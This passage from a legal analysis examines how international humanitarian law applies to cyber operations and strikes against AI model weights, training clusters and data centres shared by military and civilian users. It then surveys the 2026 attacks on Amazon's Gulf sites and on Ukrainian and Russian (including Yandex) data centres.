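Copying model weights would not meet a 2019 French document's test for an attack under IHL, which is whether a system stops providing its service, because copying leaves the service running. The document does include harm to confidentiality in its description of damage through cyberspace, which Lawfare's *Big Data and the Law of War* quotes. Pakistan also mentions confidentiality, but in connection with deleting, destroying and manipulating data that critical infrastructure needs.

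Next, C deletes the weights and every backup. The accelerators still work and could run another model, so on the narrow reading nothing is damaged. The experts who count the need to reinstall data as damage might disagree, although here the company would have no copy to reinstall and would have to retrain the model.

On the broad reading, deletion is an attack for two reasons, because C has destroyed an object, the file, and has stopped the servers from providing their service. The second reason matters to governments that accept that loss of functionality can make an operation an attack but have not decided whether data is an object. If C deleted a finished model that the company had yet to release, no service would stop, so whether the deletion was an attack would depend on whether data is an object.

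C's third option is to corrupt the run on the 70,000 training accelerators. If it secretly alters the training data, the machines keep running at full speed but produce a faulty model. Under the narrow reading, this would be an attack only if C could reasonably expect the model to injure someone or damage equipment. C might expect that if the company is training the model to control a power grid, but the expectation is harder to show for a general chatbot because so much could happen between the corrupted data and any injury. Israel's statement requires the consequences to be sufficiently close to the act.

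If data is an object, altering the company's files damages an object, so the operation is an attack. If only loss of functionality counts as damage, lawyers could argue either way, because the cluster still performs calculations but no longer produces the model the company built it to train. The argument for calling the operation an attack is weaker still if C stays outside the network and puts misleading text on public websites that the company later collects. C may then have harmed the eventual model, but it has altered none of the company's files.

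Finally, C switches off the training cluster. The method matters most on the narrow reading. The operation is an attack on either reading if C disables the cooling and expects the chips to burn out, or corrupts the chips' built-in software so badly that engineers have to replace the circuit boards. If C only halts the program that assigns work to the machines, the operation is not an attack on the narrow reading, even if the cluster is down for a week.

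In a one-day shutdown, the company would lose 1.68 million accelerator-hours (70,000 accelerators for 24 hours), plus any work done since the last checkpoint. On the broad reading, the shutdown is an attack because the cluster has stopped working and engineers must restart it. A pause of a few seconds that ended by itself would probably not meet France's test.

| Operation against the civilian campus | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
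|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Delete the weights and all backups | Not an attack | Unlawful attack on a civilian object |
| Corrupt a training run | Not an attack, unless C should expect injury or physical damage | Unlawful attack if C alters the company's files; uncertain if it plants bad data elsewhere |
| Switch off the cluster | Unlawful attack if C expects physical damage or a need for new components; otherwise not an attack | Unlawful attack, except perhaps for a very brief interruption |

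Under the narrow reading, whether an operation counts as an attack can have little to do with the harm it causes. Destroying one cooling pump would be an attack, while erasing the only copies of a model that took months to train would not. The narrow reading is useful because commanders can predict physical damage more easily than the value of a file. It also leaves armies free to use reversible cyber operations instead of bombs. But it leaves them equally free to use those operations against purely civilian companies, which they could not lawfully bomb anyway.

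The broad reading does not always favour the company. If B's army uses the model to find targets, the army's copy of the weights may be a military objective, and C could lawfully delete it if the operation also met the other rules on attacks. On the narrow reading, a file can be neither a civilian object nor a military objective, so only the hardware and buildings can qualify. UNIDIR warns that if data can be a lawful target, an attacker might try to reach it by destroying part of the data centre that holds it.

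Biggio and Kastelic identify a rule that has the opposite effect. If an attacker can gain a similar military advantage from several targets, it must choose the one it expects to endanger civilians least. If data can be a target, C might therefore have to delete the army's copy of the weights instead of bombing the building.

### Why wartime espionage is lawful

IHL has never prohibited a warring state from spying on its enemy. Article 24 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a treaty on land warfare that also reflects customary law, permits measures needed to obtain information about the enemy and the country. Biggio and Kastelic note that armies may even direct cyber espionage at the civilian population. But a soldier caught spying in disguise in enemy territory loses the right to be treated as a prisoner of war, and the enemy can try and punish them under its domestic law. This poses little threat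 to a hacker who works from an office in State C.

This permission developed around military plans and troop movements, which an army could learn about without gaining a new weapon. A copy of a model's weights is both information and a working product that C could use to write malware or analyse drone footage. IHL limits how C may use the model, for example by prohibiting attacks on civilians, but does not require C to return the copy.

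Theft is probably the most valuable of the four operations for a state whose own models lag behind, and it is also the least restricted. A state with equally good models would gain less from another copy and might prefer to shut down its enemy's computers. More legal rules would apply to that operation, at least on the broad reading.

A theft can also damage the network. If C's malware foreseeably deletes files while searching for the weights, the harm is incidental under CCDCOE's analysis because deletion was not the aim. If data is an object, C must take that harm into account under the rules on proportionality and precautions. Careful thieves will rarely cause such damage because they want to leave no trace.

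### The rules that remain

Article 57(1) of the Protocol requires the parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations generally, including those that are not attacks. Before deleting the weights, C would have to consider whether hospitals or emergency services depended on the model. Unlike proportionality, the duty sets no limit on the harm C may cause. Proving a breach would be difficult unless C had ignored an obvious danger.

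Article 48 may offer more protection because it requires the parties to direct their "operations", and not only their attacks, against military objectives. Deleting a civilian company's weights could therefore be unlawful even if it is not an attack. However, CCDCOE notes that not everyone accepts this part of Article 48 as customary law, which matters for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Lawyers who do not regard data as an object also doubt that the rule covers files. Biggio and Kastelic describe the wider duty in general terms, but they conclude that, on the narrow reading, using a wiper to delete a data centre's files without physical damage falls outside the principle of distinction.

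Certain services have special protections that apply however the wider dispute over data is settled. According to Zhou, discussions have recognised that rules protecting particular objects and activities extend to the data those objects and activities rely on. Medical services are the clearest example. If a hospital used its own AI model to read scans, C would have to respect the weights along with the hospital's other medical data. A general model would not gain the same protection just because some doctors subscribed to it.

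Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations also forbids a party to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Its wording is not limited to attacks, so it could cover the deletion of weights even on the narrow reading of Article 49. C would then need a pressing military reason to delete them, and harming a competitor of its own AI industry would not qualify.

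The 1907 rule applies to weights only if "property" includes data, a question its drafters had no reason to consider. Even if it does, copying is hard to call seizure because the company keeps its file. The property must also belong to the enemy side. The International Criminal Court has interpreted the corresponding war crime to require an owner aligned with the opposing party, and the company that owns these weights is incorporated in State A, which is not at war.

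## Duties of attacker and defender when military and civilian users share computers

If State B's army runs targeting software on the example campus, the building that houses the software can be a lawful target. State C, as the attacker, must still limit the harm to everyone else who relies on that building, and State B should already have tried to keep those people out of danger. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) observes that lawyers have written much less about the defender's duties, known as passive precautions, than about the attacker's.

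Under the proportionality rule, an attacker must weigh the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects it should expect against the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing them. Commanders make this judgment before the attack with the information they have, so a strike can be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen.

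### Two views of a shared building

Most lawyers accept that military use of part of a building can make the whole building a military objective. They disagree about what harm the attacker must then count, for example when a bomb aimed at an army's servers also destroys a bank's servers in the next room.

The United States and Israel would not count damage to the bank's servers as civilian damage. They reason that the law treats every object as either a military objective or a civilian object, so if a building is a military objective, no part of it is civilian. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, this view applies at least to indivisible objects, where an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. A data centre is usually indivisible when bombed, because fire spreads between the servers. A hacker may be able to disable one server and leave the one next to it running, so the same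 building could be divisible in a cyber operation.

The ICRC holds that an attacker must include the civilian parts of a shared object in the proportionality assessment and take feasible precautions to spare them. Klonowska and Schmitt describe this view as widely accepted. In a data centre, those parts would include any servers that the attacker can identify as serving only civilians, such as a bank's. If data qualifies as an object, the civilian files on those servers count too.

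Under both views, an attacker must take into account possible harm to the technicians inside the data centre and possible blast damage to nearby homes and offices.

The American and Israeli view is easier to apply because the attacker does not have to find out who uses which machine. But it lets the attacker leave thousands of civilian servers out of the assessment because of one military server. The ICRC's view avoids that result and remains feasible because an attacker has to count only the civilian servers it can identify.

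### Which indirect effects count

A strike on a data centre can harm people hundreds of kilometres away. On both views, the attacker must count an indirect effect if it is foreseeable and results in death, injury or physical damage. For example, if the strike would interrupt a medical service, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries among the patients who need it.

Mere inconvenience to civilians does not count in an attacker's proportionality assessment. After Iran hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, people in Dubai had trouble reaching their bank accounts. Klonowska and Schmitt say an attacker could leave such trouble out of the assessment unless it eventually led to physical consequences such as severe hunger.

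Many effects of losing a data centre are more serious than inconvenience but cause no physical harm. A welfare office might be unable to pay benefits for a week. Lawyers have not settled whether loss of service alone ever counts as harm in a proportionality assessment. The question matters because the disruption can be much worse than the damage. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the damage to Amazon's sites as moderate and the disruption as extensive. Governments that treat a disabled computer as damaged when they define an "attack" have good reason to do the same when they assess proportionality.

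The ICRC asks attackers to assess all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects of an attack, including harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. Klonowska and Schmitt caution that outsiders seldom know which services a data centre hosts, so an attacker may have little information for this assessment. Attackers should not be able to exploit this uncertainty, because the duty to take feasible precautions requires them to try to find out who depends on a site when they can. Some armed forces have machine-learning tools that project a strike's effects from population density and the location of critical infrastructure, according to a 2026 post on the ICRC's blog. Such a tool could show that a hospital is near a data centre, but it would need other information to show that the hospital's software runs there.

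### Backups and the choice between a bomb and a cyber operation

If an army can quickly resume its work elsewhere, destroying one data centre gains the attacker little and can justify very little civilian harm. UNIDIR would have attackers ignore backups when deciding whether an object is a military objective. If they also ignored backups when assessing proportionality, they could justify more civilian harm for a gain that might last only hours.

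Backups can also reduce the harm to civilians. In September 2026 Amazon said that most customers affected by the March strikes had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged facilities, Mint's *Decoded* reports. MiroHost, a hosting company in Kyiv, lost its data centre to a Russian attack on 23 September. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Scientific American article translated into Ukrainian.

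An attacker needs to estimate recovery time separately for the army's work and for each essential civilian service. The army may resume work within an hour while a small clinic without a backup loses its records permanently, or a clinic may have better backups than the army.

The rules on precautions also govern the choice of weapon. If a cyber operation is feasible and would bring the same military advantage as a bomb with less harm to civilians, the attacker must use it. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that an attacker might block the army's access to its data or disable particular servers. If only a bomb would work, and the attacker can hit just the part of the building that holds the military servers, the attacker must aim there.

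Klonowska and Schmitt base these examples on the ICRC's view that the civilian servers deserve protection. On the American and Israeli view, an attacker has reason to prefer a cyber operation if it spares the staff, the neighbours or patients who depend on the site, but not if it spares only the servers.

The word "feasible" limits the duty considerably. A cyber operation requires access to the network, and gaining it may take longer than the battle. The attacker also does not have to give up military advantage. If a cyber operation would stop the army for an hour and a bomb would stop it for a month, their military advantages are not equivalent, and the attacker may choose the bomb if the civilian harm is not excessive.

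### The criticism of the "dual-use" label

Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025), argue that the term "dual-use" has made civilian infrastructure less safe. They write that the label has blurred the line between military objectives and civilian objects since the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges and electrical system. Armed forces now apply it to objects as different as a bridge, a block of flats where fighters keep weapons, and a bank that handles the fighters' money.

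The paper concedes that many of these objects were lawful targets long before anyone called them dual-use, and that the label at least acknowledges their civilian users. But it argues that the label casts suspicion on homes, schools and hospitals and lowers inhibitions about striking them. One example is a building near Raqqa, Syria, that the coalition fighting Islamic State bombed in March 2017. The coalition first said that only Islamic State used the building and that no civilians had been harmed. Human Rights Watch found that it was a former school sheltering displaced families, and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later accepted that figure and called the building a "militant multifunctional center".

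The article uses a dataset of American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, which shows how wide the range of targets became. The dataset is weaker evidence of the label's effect, because the United States was fighting armed groups based in cities and would have faced the same choices whatever it called the buildings.

Hathaway and Revkin propose a legal clarification that matters for data centres. They want states and the ICRC to confirm that an attacker must count civilians' loss of the use of a shared object, as well as expected deaths. If fighters store weapons in one flat, an attacker would have to count the loss of the other homes in the building. Hathaway and Revkin also want attackers to count "reverberating effects", such as illness after the loss of a water plant, and the cumulative harm of repeated strikes. They consider this the best reading of existing law, but want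 it clarified because influential states disagree.

Applied to a data centre, the remedy would require an attacker to consider both the civilian servers that would be broken and what people could no longer do without them. That would help settle the dispute over loss of service in civilians' favour, though states would still need a threshold to separate the loss of a hospital's scheduling system from the loss of a video game.

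The American and Israeli reply relies on the text of the rule, which lists death, injury and damage to civilian objects but not loss of use. On this view, damage to a shared building is irrelevant because the building is a military objective. Alcala and Nasu, writing separately for the Lieber Institute, also call "dual-use" misleading, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that without a middle category, civilian use cannot preserve an object's protection once it meets the test for a military objective. Their argument does not answer Hathaway and Revkin's main proposal, which accepts that the object may be a target and concerns only what the attacker must count.

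A more practical objection is that counting civilian use rewards an army for sharing computers with civilians. The more hospitals and banks use a data centre, the harder it becomes to justify bombing the army's servers inside it. The American view removes much of that reward, but civilians then lose protection because of a choice their army made. The law addresses this by giving the army's own government a duty to keep military and civilian users apart.

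### The defender's duty

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to a conflict, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. Rule 22 of the ICRC's study of customary law is similar, and it matters for states that are not party to the Protocol.

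Rule 121 of the Tallinn Manual applies the Article 58 duty to cyber operations. Klonowska and Schmitt read it as requiring states to separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems. In *Taking care against the computer* (2021), McKenzie and Massingham go further, seeing nothing in Article 58's wording to stop a crowded computer network from counting as a "densely populated area". They also argue that the duty covers operations that disable computers without physical damage, and so would not count as attacks on a narrow reading of that term.

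A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, which include what the army needs for its operations to succeed. This gives governments a lot of discretion. For example, a state can say that it has no adequate computers of its own, and an outsider will find that hard to disprove. Even if a defender neglects its duty, the attacker is still bound by its own duties.

Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways for a state to separate military from civilian computing. The most complete is to keep military work out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea has a Defense Integrated Data Center for sensitive documents and operational plans. This separation did not prevent North Korea from attacking the centre in 2017, but it protected civilian data and services, which Klonowska and Schmitt write were unaffected.

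A state that needs a commercial provider can ask for physically separate equipment. Amazon makes modular data centres for the Pentagon, self-contained units that the armed forces can deploy to places with little infrastructure. An army could put one on a base, where destroying it would not also destroy a bank's servers.

If neither is possible, the state could at least place military work only in data centres that do not support critical civilian services, such as healthcare or banking. This is the weakest form of separation because other civilians remain exposed, but it requires the least from the provider.

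### How far a cloud provider can separate its customers

Cloud companies already separate customers' data. One physical server can run several "virtual machines" that behave like separate computers, and software prevents one customer from reading another's files. But customers may share processors, network equipment, electricity and cooling. The provider's scheduling software can also move work between machines, so an army's program may not stay on the same server.

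*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) recommends that states and their armed forces separate military from civilian cloud systems as far as feasible. Where full separation is not possible, they should isolate military data and models, the systems that run those models, and the scheduling software that assigns military work to machines. If the army and the public use different servers but the same scheduling software, an intruder who breaks the scheduler can stop both military and civilian work.

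| Arrangement | What military and civilian users may still share | Protection for civilians from a cyber operation | Protection for civilians from a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machines | Servers, scheduling software, power, cooling, building | Good only if the attacker can single out the army's account | None |
| Reserved servers | Scheduling software, power, cooling, building | Better, especially with separate scheduling software | Little |
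| Separate building on one campus | Sometimes power, cooling and network connections | Strong if the control systems are separate | Depends on distance and shared equipment |
| Separate site | Sometimes the provider's staff and management software | Strong if the management software is also separate | Strong |

Software can protect civilians from a careful hacker, but protecting them from a bomb requires physical distance between military and civilian computers. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation, and whether the state that hosts the data centre, the state whose army uses it, or the provider should arrange it. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, wants a clear firewall between military and civilian uses, though a technical firewall would not stop a drone strike.

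Separate sites are possible for some customers. Cloud companies divide their networks into geographical regions, and Microsoft says it reserves two of its American regions for the Pentagon. Smaller states may not spend enough to get their own region. Complete separation is also sometimes impossible because, as McKenzie and Massingham point out, military and civilian systems use many of the same cables and radio frequencies.

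### What separation costs

Buzatu reports that American policy favours adopting or buying commercial AI and cloud services before creating new ones. Israel has argued that large technology companies give it processing power and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. An army that leaves the shared cloud may therefore have older chips and fewer engineers.

An army that moves to its own site also loses the ability to borrow machines. Suppose B's army needs 3,000 accelerators on an ordinary day and 9,000 during an offensive. On the example campus, the company could lend it 6,000 of the 27,000 that serve the public. On its own site, the army would have to buy all 9,000 and leave two-thirds of them idle on most days. It would also need its own electricity and cooling. If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 9,000 would draw 13.5 megawatts.

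Moving military systems off shared computers can also have military disadvantages. Data takes time to travel, so armies prefer computers near the forces that use them when seconds matter. A large commercial network also makes data harder to destroy. *NATO’s Digital Modernisation*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, credits cloud services with safeguarding essential government and military data in Ukraine during cyberattacks and the destruction of infrastructure. If separation means keeping everything in one state-owned building, the army could lose that protection. Using several military-only sites would preserve it but cost more.

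These costs make it reasonable for some armies to keep using commercial providers. They are a weaker reason to run a targeting system on the same computers as a hospital's software, because a provider can often keep the two apart without building anything new.

### Decisions made before a war

A government that waits until it is attacked to separate its military systems from civilian ones will probably be too late. Data centres cannot be moved quickly because they depend on large supplies of electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once fighting begins.

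Article 58 addresses "the parties to the conflict", so it is less certain whether the law requires anything in peacetime. Other parts of the Conventions and Protocols already apply in peacetime, such as the duty to teach their rules to soldiers. In an August 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, Gabija Grigaitė reasons that because precautions are meant to be preventive, a state planning a military facility should likewise avoid densely populated areas and essential infrastructure as far as feasible, although no rule sets a minimum distance.

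Grigaitė's test case is a brigade-level training area that Lithuania plans near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The army compared seven sites, and the one it chose reportedly contains only twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the government's explanatory note appears to cover only the population inside the site, and gives no information about people or critical infrastructure just outside it. Grigaitė concludes that Lithuania could have shown its compliance more convincingly, not that its choice was unlawful.

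A commercial data centre is a harder case than a training area because it is civilian when the company builds it and may become a military objective years later, when an army rents some of its machines. The most important peacetime decision may therefore be the army's contract, which could require reserved servers, a separate building or a site without hospital customers. A government can change a contract much more easily than it can move a building. Some are also considering smaller, dispersed data centres to avoid collateral damage, according to a Rest of World article quoted in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*.

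### The example campus under both views

Suppose B's army uses 3,000 accelerators, 3% of those on the campus, to find targets, and can restart the work at another site within six hours. In the same building, 300 civilian accelerators run a service that reads emergency brain scans for B's hospitals. No other site has the service's software and patient records, and setting it up elsewhere would take 30 days. C has learned all this from inside the network. Its planners expect one additional patient to die each day the service is down.

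C is considering three operations. It could lock the army out of its account and erase the army's software. It could shut down the whole campus for two days without damaging anything. Or it could bomb the second building, which would destroy all 30,000 accelerators and kill five technicians. The bombing would also take the hospital service down for 30 days, so C should expect 35 civilian deaths in total.

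| Operation | What B's army loses | Civilian harm that counts on the American and Israeli view | What the ICRC's view adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the army's account | Six hours of work | None | Nothing |
| Shut down the campus for two days | Six hours of work | Two deaths | Possibly the loss of service from civilian machines in the same building |
| Bomb the second building | Six hours of work and the use of 3,000 accelerators | 35 deaths | Destruction of 27,000 civilian accelerators |

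Disabling the army's account is lawful under either view of the machines. B's army loses the same six hours as it would in a shutdown, so C may not choose the shutdown if disabling the account is feasible. The patients are civilians, and C must spare them under either view.

If C cannot single out the army's account, it might be able to justify a brief shutdown. Extending the shutdown beyond six hours gains C nothing, because the army will have resumed work elsewhere by then. The last 42 hours of a two-day shutdown would therefore harm only civilians and account for seven-eighths of the expected deaths. The shutdown would also idle the 70,000 training accelerators in the other building. That building is a separate civilian object, so the interruption would count under both views if loss of service counts at all.

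Bombing is very hard to justify on either view. C would kill 35 civilians to cause a six-hour interruption and destroy machines that the army can replace by renting others. The answer might change if those six hours decided a major battle, for instance because B's drones could not find C's troops as they crossed a river. Even then, C would have to use the cyber operation instead if it was feasible and would bring the same advantage.

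Without the hospital service, the two views differ more. Under the American and Israeli view, C would weigh its advantage against the deaths of the five technicians and any harm outside the building. Under the ICRC's view, C would also have to count the destruction of 27,000 civilian accelerators, worth $810 million at an assumed $30,000 each. If C could strike when the building was empty, it might have almost nothing to weigh against its advantage under the American and Israeli view.

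The army's 3% share of the campus does not decide any of these cases. C would have a much stronger case for bombing if the army's work could not move for 30 days and the hospital service could switch to a backup immediately, even though the army would be using the same number of machines.

If the army can resume its work elsewhere in six hours, B will struggle to argue that moving it off the campus before the war was not feasible, unless the other site also serves hospitals or is too small to use for long. B could also pay for a second copy of the hospital service, which would take 300 accelerators at another site, or 0.3% of the number on the campus.

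## How warring states treated commercial data centres in 2026

Commercial data centres were attacked in two wars in 2026. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf from March, and data centres inside Iran were also hit. Russia began striking Ukraine's data centres systematically in September, and Ukraine struck Russia's in October. The reasons each government gave matter as well as the damage, because they indicate what it thinks the law requires.

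Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August, according to Egypt Independent (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russian attacks from 23 September damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* counts five Russian sites that Ukraine struck between 8 and 18 October. These figures add up to at least 18 data centres if each of the eight Ukrainian companies had its own site.

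### Iran's strikes on Amazon and the strikes inside Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards when a drone landed nearby, and Klonowska and Schmitt could not tell whether Iran had aimed at it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the strikes in the Emirates as highly likely to have been deliberate. Data centres are large buildings, and Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely.

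IHL applied to these strikes even though neither Gulf state had attacked Iran. Klonowska and Schmitt reason that Iran started an armed conflict with both countries by bombarding targets there that were not American bases.

Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. On the view that data is not an object, losing that data would not count as damage.

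Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April. It also cites a claim by Iranian state media that Iran attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site again in July, and satellite images showed extensive damage.

Iran also published lists of targets. On 11 March the Tasnim news agency named dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, according to The Intercept. On 31 March state media threatened American companies by name, among them Apple, Intel, Meta and Nvidia. The first list identified particular facilities, which an attacker could assess individually. Under the second, ownership by a named company was enough to make a site a target, although a site such as a sales office might contribute nothing to American military action.

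Also on 11 March, a missile hit a Tehran data centre run by the state-owned Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech, citing The Jerusalem Post, says US or Israeli forces apparently fired it. SMEX cites reports of strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A data centre that supports the Guard's operations would be a lawful target. Treating the bank's data centre as a lawful target would require separate evidence of military use, because state ownership does not make an object military.

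### How Iran's explanation changed

Iranian state television's first explanation was that Iran struck the sites "to identify" their role. Taken literally, this means Iran struck before it had evidence of that role. The Intercept paraphrases the broadcast differently, as saying that Iran was trying to highlight the role. In that version the strike was not a search for evidence, but drawing attention to a building's role is not a military advantage either.

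Klonowska and Schmitt think Iran more likely struck because American or other forces might have been using the sites. They found no public information showing that any armed force was using them. If one was, they think AI work is a more plausible use than storage, because armies want urgent computing done near the fighting. This general reasoning makes military use conceivable, but if Iran had nothing more to go on, the presumption of civilian status should have protected the buildings.

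By July, Iran was giving a reason closer to the legal test. iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* reports that after a strike on 21 July, Iran said it had attacked Amazon again because the company provided cloud services to US military intelligence. Intelligence work can make a data centre a military objective, but the reported claim was about Amazon's services in general, and Iran also needed evidence about the Bahrain site.

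### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia destroyed a backup government data centre in Kyiv in February 2022. The attacks of September 2026 were the first on commercial data centres on such a scale, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), a chronology from a Russian-language broadcaster. It records these strikes in Kyiv, among others:

| Date in September | Sites | Reported effect |
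|---|---|---|
| 17 | De Novo data centre and a building with equipment of the mobile operator Kyivstar | No serious outages |
| 20 | BeMobile, for the second time | No serious outages |
| 23 | New Telco and United DC | Connection problems for about 100,000 households |
| 24 | Kyivstar and Parkovyi, which RTVI calls the country's largest data centre | Faults at a large bank |
| 25 | Datagroup and Cosmonova | Cosmonova's data centre destroyed; television channels interrupted |

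One strike hit a data centre in a Kyiv business district and killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that Kyivstar and Parkovyi supplied communications and computing power to Ukraine's armed forces, and that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. If these claims were true and the strikes offered a definite military advantage, the sites were military objectives.

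But the ministry also called the campaign a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. That phrase describes cutting people off from the internet, which is not a military advantage. In Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine's Military Command* (2026), retired Russian colonel Rustem Klupov said the strikes would disrupt command posts and front-line units, but would also disrupt the economy and affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Only the disruption of military operations counts towards the legal test.

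Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, answered that the data centres were "crucial civilian infrastructure" and not a military target. His strongest point concerned warnings of missile and drone attacks, which reach people over the networks Russia was hitting. Russia would have to count any foreseeable deaths from missed warnings, even on the American and Israeli view of shared buildings.

### Sasovo and the other Russian sites

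Early on 8 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data centre in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region. It belongs to Yandex, which provides search, email, taxis and cloud computing across Russia and develops an AI model, YandexGPT. Nobody was injured. Yandex closed the whole site, which holds tens of thousands of servers, and disruption spread during the day to banks, Russian Railways and news outlets. Meduza suggests that attempts to move computing work to other sites may have caused some of the later failures.

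Ukraine hit two more Yandex data centres within days, but sources give different dates for the strikes. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, citing the Russian outlet T-Invariant, dates the Kaluga strike to 8 October and the Sasovo strike to 9 October. But Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026) was already reporting damage at Sasovo on 8 October, so the order in Volný's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* is more reliable. The table takes its dates and each machine's peak speed from Volný. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

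| Site | Date | Supercomputers | What Yandex confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | Chervonenkis (29.42 petaflops) and Lyapunov (20.03) | Fire; all operations suspended |
| Kaluga | 9 October | None of the three | Several modules completely out of service |
| Vladimir | 11 October | Galushkin (20.64 petaflops) | Complete shutdown |

Sasovo therefore housed about 70% of the three supercomputers' combined peak capacity. Yandex says it has five large data centres, while *Data centre warfare* (2026), from DIESL, a research group at Aalto and Oxford universities, counts six. Yandex has described Sasovo as its largest site, but the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi says Kaluga is the largest.

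The machines were valuable mainly because Yandex could not easily replace them. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to about 100th because sanctions prevent Yandex from upgrading it. All three supercomputers use A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Reports conflict on what happened to the supercomputers. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by T-Invariant, which found that all three had stopped indefinitely. The data centres cool their servers with outside air, so soot got into the racks and caused short circuits. T-Invariant estimated that cleaning could take up to half a year and replacing damaged chips could take years. In November, however, TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* reported a belief that all three machines were intact and that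 Yandex had probably moved them or was moving them.

Yandex has refused to say whether the strikes affected the supercomputers. A satellite image from 20 October shows heavy destruction at Sasovo, according to a Korean HeadTopics summary of work by the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British research group. The image supports T-Invariant's account of a serious fire but does not show the condition of particular machines.

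### Whether Sasovo was a lawful target

The Yandex data centre may not have been the target. It stands on the grounds of the Sasta machine-tool plant, whose products Russian arms manufacturers use. Britain has had sanctions on the plant since 2024. The Kyiv Independent could not establish which of the two Ukraine meant to hit (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). If Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the first question would be whether the plant contributed to military action, and the damage to Yandex would be assessed for proportionality. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days make the data centre the more likely target.

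In that case, Sasovo resembles the training building on the example campus, because a company was using the machines to develop its own model. Ukraine would need evidence that Russia's armed forces were using the site or had arranged to use it.

Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology cited by Kyiv Independent, describes one possible connection through Russia's announced plans to share data on drone attacks with AI developers for training models. The newspaper adds that Russia's military AI programmes have usually been separate from commercial ones but depend on some of the same computers, chips and specialists. A plan to train models on drone data at Sasovo would be good evidence that the building has a military purpose, but the announced plans are much weaker evidence because they concern Russian developers in general.

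Civilian harm would matter even if Sasovo was a military objective. DIESL found that the October outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Most of these failures were inconveniences, but glucose monitors matter more to a proportionality assessment because people with diabetes may rely on them to avoid dangerous blood-sugar levels.

The next targets were a Sberbank data centre in the Saratov region, on 14 October, and one belonging to the social media company VK. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian version of a Politico article, reports that Sberbank said its services were unaffected. The site was still under construction, so Ukraine's legal case depended on what Russia intended to do there.

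On 2 November, President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information resources. The authorities can take over this capacity at 24 hours' notice. The decree came too late to justify the October strikes. It may strengthen Ukraine's argument about intended use in future strikes, but it is weak evidence, because the state might use the reserved machines for tax records or pensions. The rule also applies to every data centre, so it does not show which ones the army will use.

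### Retaliation and reprisals

Kyiv described its strikes on the Russian data centres as retaliation. A senior official anonymously told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that "two can play" this game, and Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, used almost the same words in public.

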